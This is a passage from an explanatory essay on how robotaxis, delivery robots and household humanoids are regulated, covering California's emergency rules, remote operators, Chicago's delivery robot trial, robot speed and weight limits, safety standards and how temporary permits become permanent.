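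A notice is closer to an official complaint than to a fine. The firm must report it to the DMV within 72 hours. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, a notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the firm can contest it. Critics object that the law does not specify what happens to a firm that receives a notice or fails to report one, according to Land Line, a magazine for lorry drivers.

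The critics have a point, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a company the size of Waymo. A pattern of notices could hurt it more. New state regulations, summarised in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), allow the department to limit a firm's fleet size, locations and speeds, or the weather in which its cars may drive. This depends on officers writing the notices, and Potter found no report of a citation after the traffic break on Interstate 280.

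#### The emergency rules

A law that also took effect on 1 July 2026 gives emergency officials several ways to reach a driverless car. The text published by FindLaw requires firms to run a free telephone line and have a remote operator answer within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link for officials standing near it. The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If the car has manual controls that someone on the spot can use, police and firefighters must have access to them in an emergency, and the firm must train them. (Lorries weighing more than 10,000 pounds are exempt from the rules on voice links and manual controls.)

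Officials can also declare an emergency exclusion zone by sending the firm an address, a junction or a set of coordinates and saying how long it will last. Within two minutes, the firm must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

The duty to issue a direction is weaker than a duty to clear the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its draft definition of these zones after commenters objected that it went further than the law. The final version requires the firm to "issue direction to its fleet". But the department's announcement says that cars inside a zone must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations may lead to restrictions or suspension. If a firm sends the direction on time but its car stays in the zone, the firm has arguably met the definition and may still face a penalty.

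These rules suit a house fire, which can last for hours, better than a traffic break. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers almost 900 metres in the 30 seconds that a firm has to answer the telephone, and about 3.5 kilometres in two minutes. An officer who is weaving across the lanes to slow traffic also can't look up a number. A car that recognises patrol cars would help her far more than a fast telephone line.

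### What remote operators do

Most of the emergency rules depend on a remote operator. California's regulations distinguish between two jobs that news reports often confuse. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates the car in real time, while a remote assistant gives it information, advice or a new goal and leaves the driving to the software.

When the software in a Waymo car can't determine something, such as whether a lane is blocked, the car sends a question and camera images to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, but the software still controls the driving. Delay is one reason the assistant doesn't drive the car remotely. If the picture reaches a remote driver a quarter of a second late, a car travelling at 65 miles per hour has already moved seven metres. California now requires firms to report the average and maximum delay between car and assistant, and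 to explain what the car will do if the connection fails.

Human advice can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to federal investigators, the assistant said no, and the car passed the bus while the signals were flashing. The assistant had the authority to settle the question but, for whatever reason, missed what a driver at the scene would have seen.

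Each assistant covers many cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one for every 15 to 20. The two firms may not have counted the same jobs. The ratio alone is also a poor measure of workload, which depends on how often cars request help and how long each request takes to answer.

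#### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped and blocked intersections, as California Insider reported in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. Its cars got through more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer.

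Some invented numbers show how fast this can happen. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day five requests arrive each minute, and nobody waits long. In a power cut, 40 arrive each minute, and the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting for an answer, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. Meanwhile, the waiting cars block other robotaxis, which may ask for help too.

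A firm can staff for the average number of requests as long as cars get into difficulty at different times. A power cut, earthquake or flood puts them all in difficulty at once, just when fire crews also need the streets clear and may be calling the firm. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could pass dead traffic lights with fewer checks. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check in the conditions where the company had thought one might be needed. Keeping more assistants on duty would preserve the check, but the firm would have to pay people who have little to do on most days.

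### Who controls a humanoid at home

In a home, a humanoid robot's owner, its maker, its remote operator and any guests can all have a claim over what it does, and there is usually no police officer present to overrule them. They also have competing claims over what its cameras record.

The robotics firm 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid, Neo, in October 2025, at $20,000 each. When the robot can't do a chore by itself, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee wearing a headset sees through the robot's cameras and controls its body. The company said operators would need the owner's approval to take control, and that owners could blur people in the picture and put parts of the home off limits.

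This is traded control, and the owner decides when the trade happens. Blame is fairly clear under Flemisch and colleagues' test. If the operator knocks a pan of boiling water off the stove, the owner should not be responsible merely because she approved the session, since she could neither foresee the movement nor stop it in time. The operator should be responsible only for what the cameras and controls allowed him to do, and the maker should be responsible for the rest.

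Guests don't get to approve an operator's use of the robot's cameras. A babysitter may not know that the robot has an operator, or may find it hard to object in her employer's house. The owner's consent may not be legally sufficient. California, for example, generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it. A light that showed when a person was looking through the cameras would at least let guests leave the room.

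People who agree to a robot's cameras can still lose control of the images. In 2022 *MIT Technology Review* reported that a contractor's workers, hired to label images from test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner, had posted some of them in social media groups. One showed a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to share data with the maker, iRobot. A humanoid robot sees more of a home than a vacuum cleaner does, and its cameras are high enough to capture people's faces, screens and letters.

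Strangers can also take control of a robot. In 2024 hackers took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted insults through their speakers. A vacuum cleaner can do little worse than that, but a humanoid robot could use its hands to open the front door.

The people who live with the robot may disagree. In shared homes, whoever installs the smart devices tends to have the most control over them. If a couple separates and the man who set up the robot moves out, he may still be able to see into the house. The maker could help by letting any adult who lives there see who has access and ask for that access to be removed, though the maker would then have to judge who lives there. The robot's software can't be relied on to settle such disputes, because language models in the simulated household described earlier did worst when several people wanted different things.

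It might be better to divide authority by the kind of order. The owner could choose the chores and the rooms. Anyone in the home could tell the robot not to touch or film them, and the owner could not override this. Operators would see only the room they were working in, and the maker could repair the software without watching the household.

Letting everyone stop a robot is difficult because an immediate halt can be dangerous. Factories put emergency stop buttons within reach because halting a machine usually makes it safer. But a humanoid that freezes while helping an elderly man out of a chair could drop him. If a child shouts "stop" at that moment, the robot should lower the man back into the chair before it stops.

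## Who decides where machines may operate

A householder can decide which rooms a robot may enter because the house is hers. Nobody has that kind of control over a pavement or a street. People already use these spaces, firms want to run robots there, and city councils, states and national governments each claim some power to decide who may use them.

### Permits, fees, standards and bans

A staged permit lets a firm start with limited operations and expand them if they go well. California, for example, has separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. Stages are useful only if officials decide beforehand what counts as failing a stage.

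A cap limits the number of machines, and an exclusion zone keeps them out of particular places. Both limit the harm that machines can do while officials are still learning about them. But they also limit what officials can learn, because nine robots provide less evidence than 900, and a machine that behaves well on a wide, quiet pavement may not do so outside a railway station.

Cities can charge firms for space they would otherwise use for free, and can require them to share data on what happens there. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports that Washington, D.C., and West Hollywood are working with delivery robot firms to track pavement problems and raise revenue. It adds that these firms have been more willing than companies such as Waymo to give cities data. A city that comes to depend on the revenue may find it harder to refuse the robots.

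Product safety standards apply before a machine reaches the street, and liability applies after it injures someone or damages property. In March 2026 a Serve robot and a Coco robot shattered two Chicago bus shelters within days of each other. According to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, the firms had to pay for the repairs, which gave them a reason to fix the fault without the city telling them how. Liability does much less to prevent small harms, because nobody sues over half a minute stuck behind a robot, even if thousands of people each lose that much time. The maker of faulty software can also escape liability if the law covers only physical goods. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, close that gap by treating software as a product.

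An outright ban on robots is the easiest rule to enforce, because an officer only has to see one to know that somebody has broken the ban.

### Speed and weight on the pavement

Virginia passed the first American state law on delivery robots in 2017, after its sponsors worked with Starship. Pennsylvania followed in 2020 with a law that classifies the robots as pedestrians and sets a weight limit 11 times Virginia's. San Francisco nearly banned them in 2017 but instead allowed only a few test permits. Japan and South Korea set national rules in 2023.

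| Place | Top speed on pavements | Size or weight limit | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (2017 law) | 10 mph | 50 lb (23 kg) unloaded | Cities could ban them |
| Pennsylvania (2020 law) | 12 mph | 550 lb (250 kg) unloaded | Up to 25 mph on roads |
| San Francisco (2017 rules) | 3 mph | None comparable | Nine robots in the city, each with a person within 30 feet |
| Toronto (since 2021) | Banned | Banned | Also banned from cycle lanes |
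| Japan | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide, 120 cm high | Firms notify the prefecture's public safety commission |
| South Korea | 15 km/h (9.3 mph) up to 100 kg, 10 km/h up to 230 kg, 5 km/h up to 500 kg | 500 kg | Robots need a safety certificate and insurance |

The energy a robot carries into a collision is half its mass times the square of its speed. An unloaded robot at Virginia's weight and speed limits carries about 230 joules, and one at Pennsylvania's carries about 3,600, nearly 16 times as much. The Korean limits require heavier robots to go slowly enough that they would hit no harder than lighter ones. A 100 kg robot at 15 km/h and a 230 kg robot at 10 km/h both carry a little under 900 joules, and a 500 kg robot at 5 km/h carries about 480.

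Crash tests give some idea of which speeds are safe. Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard drove a service robot into dummies at 3.1 metres per second (6.9 mph). They estimated a 50% risk of serious chest injury for a child and a 33% risk of a broken shin for an adult. They calculated that either keeping the impact speed below 1.5 metres per second or adding enough padding would bring the risks under 5%. San Francisco's speed limit is just below that threshold, and Japan's is just above it. Chicago's robots can reach 5 mph, or 2.2 metres per second. But impact speed includes the pedestrian's own speed, so a collision between a San Francisco robot and someone walking briskly towards it could still exceed the threshold. These figures come from tests of one type of robot, and they don't apply if a robot brakes in time to avoid a collision.

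States also differ in how much they leave to cities. Virginia's first law let cities keep the robots out. Florida's allows them on pavements throughout the state, so a city there can add rules for their safe operation but cannot refuse them because it thinks its pavements are too crowded. Japan gives towns even less say. A firm that meets the national requirements only has to notify the prefectural commission, which can act against the firm if it breaks the rules.

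### The case made by disabled pedestrians

Limits on speed and weight would not have helped Ackerman, the wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, because the robot on her ramp was standing still. A wheelchair user needs about three feet of clear pavement to get past a stopped robot. A robot two feet wide leaves four feet when it stops at the edge of a six-foot pavement, but only two feet on a four-foot pavement, where a wheelchair user may have to turn back or go into the road. San Francisco's rules therefore kept robots to pavements more than six feet wide.

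A pavement robot delays someone who can step off the kerb by only a second or two, so averaging the delay across all pedestrians would hide most of the harm to people who can't. Disabled campaigners argue that access to a pavement is a right, which a city can't give up for other people's convenience. American law partly supports them, since it requires cities to keep their pavements accessible. In Toronto, the council's accessibility committee recommended the city's ban on these robots.

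Firms reply that robots can help make pavements more accessible. Next City reports that Coco and another operator, Robot.com, are investing in tools and partnerships to do this. Robots that travel the same streets all day could find broken ramps for a city to repair, and disabled people who find shopping difficult may want the deliveries. Neither use requires robots to stop on ramps. Camron Bridgford, a consultant who worked on robot trials in four American cities, told Next City that missing pavements, poor ramps and bad maintenance had been the biggest structural barriers. She may well be right, but a pavement that is already too narrow is a poor place to add a robot.

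Santa Monica offers some evidence that robots and pedestrians can coexist. Coco runs 50 to 100 robots there, and the official in charge says complaints are rare. But complaints reflect only what people bother to report, and Chicago received many more complaints once somebody made reporting easy.

### Chicago's temporary robots

Chicago's council approved a small trial of delivery robots in September 2022. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* (2022) places the trial under the city's permits for unusual new businesses, which last two years and are "non-renewable". The permits restricted the robots to specified zones. The transport department was to find out whether the robots could work "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

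By May 2025 Coco's Chicago permit was about to expire, though the firm had been running robots in the city only since late 2024. A city councillor proposed renewing it. The licensing department said the extension would give the company and the city more time to test the business (McDevitt, 2025, *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*). The proposal would also let the robots carry advertisements. The trial now runs until May 2027, so the council evidently agreed to the extra two years.

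Serve's robots arrived in September 2025, and opposition grew quickly. Josh Robertson, a resident who says he first thought "Finally, droids are here", changed his mind when he and his family stepped aside for one. His petition asked the city to pause the trial until it had published its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) counted more than 2,350 signatures and 350 incident reports by 8 December. The campaign's own page, *Chicago sidewalks are for people*, reported that more than 900 people had filled in its incident form by February 2026.

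The most common complaint about delivery robots in Chicago was that they obstructed people, including those with wheelchairs, walkers and crutches, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. One man, Anthony Jonas, tripped over a robot, hit his eyelid on its flag and needed stitches.

The firms, by contrast, reported only a handful of safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles on Chicago's pavements in 2025. Both counts could be accurate, because the permit requires firms to report injuries, and a robot can block a ramp without injuring anyone. But the petition's form attracts people who already dislike the robots, and nobody seems to have checked each report. WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026) notes that the city reviews monthly reports from both firms. Publishing these reports would cost the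 city little and settle some of the argument, but the city would have to count blocked pavements itself to settle the rest.

In practice, individual aldermen decided where the robots could go next. Serve and Coco wanted to expand across the 1st Ward, and its alderman, Daniel La Spata, surveyed residents. In *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward*, La Spata (2026) announced that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion, so neither firm could go further. He let Coco stay in the small part of the ward where it already worked.

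Alderman William Hall invited the robots to Chicago's South Side. Serve Robotics' *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward* describes a June 2026 event where the firm gave away meals from local restaurants and displayed a robot decorated by a local artist. Hall said that new technology usually reached the South Side last, if at all, and that the 6th Ward would have this one "on our terms". CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that by early December Serve was delivering in three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents.

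Neither alderman had very good evidence of local consent, though both could claim it. Hundreds of people answered La Spata's survey, but those with strong feelings were presumably the most likely to respond. Nearly 100 people came to the free lunch, about one for every 480 residents of the three neighbourhoods. Hall's point about who gets new technology still deserves weight. If only wards with well-organised opponents can refuse robots, firms will test them in the other wards.

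In September 2026, a runner filmed Coco robots blocking a pavement. The firm cleared them within minutes. According to ABC7 Chicago, Coco said that a deployment error had sent several robots along the same new route as they left their station, and that it had since added safeguards. The incident was small, but a ward's residents could not have judged the risk of it by watching one robot go past.

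### Who licenses robotaxis

Californian cities have even less power over robotaxis than Chicago's aldermen have over delivery robots. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. Cities license ordinary taxis, but robotaxis come under state rules originally meant for chartered cars and limousines. A 2024 bill would have given cities a say, but its sponsor withdrew it.

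On 14 September 2026, San Diego's city council voted unanimously to urge the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). The resolution changed nothing on the streets. It is a request, as Giraudet (2026) explains in *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, although that headline and some others made it sound like regulation. As background, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) describes a series of incidents in which the cars had got in the way of emergency crews. Local transport officials renewed the demand in November, which *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) links to the state's freeway ban and to an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

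The best argument for state control of robotaxis is that cars cross city boundaries, while delivery robots mostly do not. California has more than 480 cities. If a dozen in the middle of Los Angeles County refused robotaxis, the cars would have to drive around those cities, and service would be worse in the cities that allowed them. States can also afford engineers who understand the cars' software. The best argument for city control is that a city's fire crews and bus drivers deal with a stopped robotaxi, while the officials who licensed it may be hundreds of miles away.

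Cities could have powers over robotaxis that stop short of a veto. A city could close a street to them during a festival, set where they pick people up, or require a firm to answer the fire department's complaints. These powers would deal with most of what San Diego's officials seem worried about without dividing the region into cities that allow robotaxis and cities that ban them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives local authorities a say over self-driving services that resemble taxis. The national government authorises each self-driving vehicle, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The safety principles under the Act must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average driver, with whom Waymo usually compares its cars. To permit a taxi-like service, the government also needs the consent of the authority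 that licenses taxis in the area, which in London is Transport for London. When deciding whether to grant a passenger permit, the government must consider whether the service will improve understanding of what older and disabled people need.

British ministers announced in June 2025 that small-scale passenger pilots could start in spring 2026. They planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. Britain will therefore have some experience of robotaxis before its permanent rules apply, and officials can still change the detailed regulations if the pilots go badly.

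In China, national ministries set the framework for trials, and city governments choose the districts and roads. Firms typically start with a safety driver behind the wheel, move that person to the passenger seat, and then supervise remotely. Shenzhen passed its own rules in 2022. If a driverless car there is at fault in a crash, its owner or manager pays first and can then try to recover the money from the maker, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove whose software failed. Beijing's rules took effect in April 2025.

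A Chinese city can thus do what San Diego wants to do. But its government often wants to attract the robotaxi industry as well as regulate it, and residents have few ways to refuse. Local control amounts to local consent only if residents can influence the decision.

### Safety standards written for other robots

A city that licenses a robot wants to know that somebody has tested it. The obvious standard to ask for is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers robots that fetch things, robots that help people move, and robots that carry people. It was written mainly for robots that help a particular person, who can learn how the robot behaves.

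*On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Pericle Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) argues that the standard does not deal adequately with robots that move among pedestrians. Passers-by are untrained, and some are toddlers. In a crowd, a robot that swerves away from one person may hit another, and one that stops suddenly may trip the person behind it. A maker also needs to know how hard a robot may safely bump into someone, but there were no agreed figures for this when the committee wrote the standard. A city could therefore learn little from a valid certificate about how the robot would behave outside a football ground.

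The draft revision widens the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including those in public places. Committees still need good data about crowds to write a sensible limit, and the wider scope alone doesn't provide it.

Humanoids pose a different problem, because a two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power. Another ISO committee is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must actively keep their balance. It is for industrial workplaces, where employers can train staff and mark out areas of the floor. Humanoids are already on sale to households, and a home with a toddler will need different safeguards.

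The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. Its requirements for machines that move autonomously include a way for a supervisor to stop them remotely. Where a safety function relies on machine learning that changes the machine's behaviour, an outside body must assess it, and the maker's own declaration of compliance isn't enough. The regulation protects anyone in a machine's danger zone, including bystanders. However, its requirement that autonomous machines explain what they are about to do refers to operators, so pedestrians have no corresponding right to be told whether a robot is about to turn.

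Standards also can't settle whether a robot should be on a street at all. Even if every robot passes every test, twenty in one morning may be too many for that street.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes how a technology is easy to change before people know what harm it will do, but by the time they know, so many others depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In Chicago in 2022, nobody could have known that the robots would drive into bus shelters. By the time people found out, two firms had fleets and depots, and restaurants relied on them.

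A little arithmetic shows how limited early knowledge can be. Suppose that delivery robots seriously injure someone once in every 100,000 miles. The chance that the 30,000 miles of 2025 would produce no such injury is about 74%, so a clean first year would prove very little. A fleet of 75 robots, each covering ten miles a day, would travel 100,000 miles in about four and a half months and soon reveal the problem. By then the city would have a fleet of 75 robots. (Cities can partly escape this by pooling their data. Coco said in March 2026 that its robots had covered more than a million miles of deliveries, most of which must have been elsewhere.)

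People who favour permissive trials think officials should let machines operate unless there is good evidence of harm, because only use reveals what goes wrong. Chicago's mayor, Brandon Johnson, took this view after the bus shelter crashes, saying the trial was "serving its purpose". If robotaxis are as safe as Waymo's figures suggest, keeping them out of a city also leads to injuries each year that they would have prevented. The argument is weaker for delivery robots, whose benefit is a cheaper or cleaner delivery. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, says a burrito delivered by robot would otherwise come by car. Some would, but others would come by bicycle, and cheap delivery may lead people to order more often.

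"Trial" is a poor word for this because the people at risk never agreed to take part. Medical researchers have to get their patients' consent and decide beforehand what results would make them stop. Chicago did neither. The city could hardly have got consent from every pedestrian, but it could have said beforehand how many blocked pavements would be too many.

Advocates of precaution would require a firm to show that its machine is safe before deploying it in public, as Toronto's ban does. This approach suits cases where the people harmed get nothing in return. Yet a firm can't show how its robots behave on Toronto's pavements without putting them there, so the city has to rely on evidence from places that took the risk. Precaution can also stop a machine from being improved enough to be shown safe, as Britain's Locomotive Acts may have done to light steam vehicles.

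Supporters of local consent care more about who weighs the evidence than about how much there is. People disagree about whether faster lunch delivery is worth a more crowded pavement, and crash data can't settle that. It seems fair that those who use the pavement should decide. But wheelchair users are a minority in every ward, and a majority that likes the robots could vote for rules that leave wheelchair users stuck. No ward should therefore be able to vote away protections such as clear ramps and a minimum width of clear pavement. With those protections in place, it matters much less if some wards allow the robots and others don't.

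Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, since some will turn out to be wrong. This favours small trials over both bans and state laws that take away a city's power to refuse machines, but only if somebody can end the trials in practice.

### How temporary rules become permanent

Chicago's two-year permit was meant to be non-renewable, but the council extended it because the city had not learned enough. This will often happen, since firms arrive late and robots change. If a city continues a trial when the evidence is favorable and also when there is too little of it, only unfavorable evidence can end the trial, and Chicago was relying largely on the firms to report that evidence.

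A trial also gives some people a reason to want it to continue. Restaurants gain a cheap courier, customers get used to the service, and the firm hires local staff. Advertising on the robots gives the firm another source of income to defend. Pedestrians who lose a few seconds each day have less reason to attend a hearing. Serve expanded on the South Side about six months before its permission was due to end. This makes commercial sense, and it means more people will notice if the council lets the trial lapse.

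If a permit has an expiry date, supporters need a council majority to renew it, and the service ends if the council is too divided to act. If the permit continues until revoked, opponents need the majority, and a divided council leaves the service running. An expiry date is a weak protection, though, when councillors treat renewal as routine, as with the 2025 extension. It would be stronger if the city had to publish its findings some months earlier and could not renew the permit without them.

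Regulators can act sooner if they can revoke a permit than if they must wait for it to expire. California imposed the freeway ban that Paoletto describes while Waymo's permission was still in force, which immediately shifted the burden of proof to the firm. But regulators have to be willing to use this power. Officials would find it easier to act if the permit specified what would trigger action, such as a certain number of blocked ramps per thousand deliveries, and kept the fleet at its existing size until the next review.

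A firm that might lose its permit in six months will not spend much on better robots or a depot, and may choose a city with less oversight. Longer permits with clear conditions for revocation would give a careful firm more security than short ones that depend on the council's discretion. If Chicago's council does not act by May 2027, the city's permission will end, and the robots on the South Side will have to stop less than six months after arriving there.
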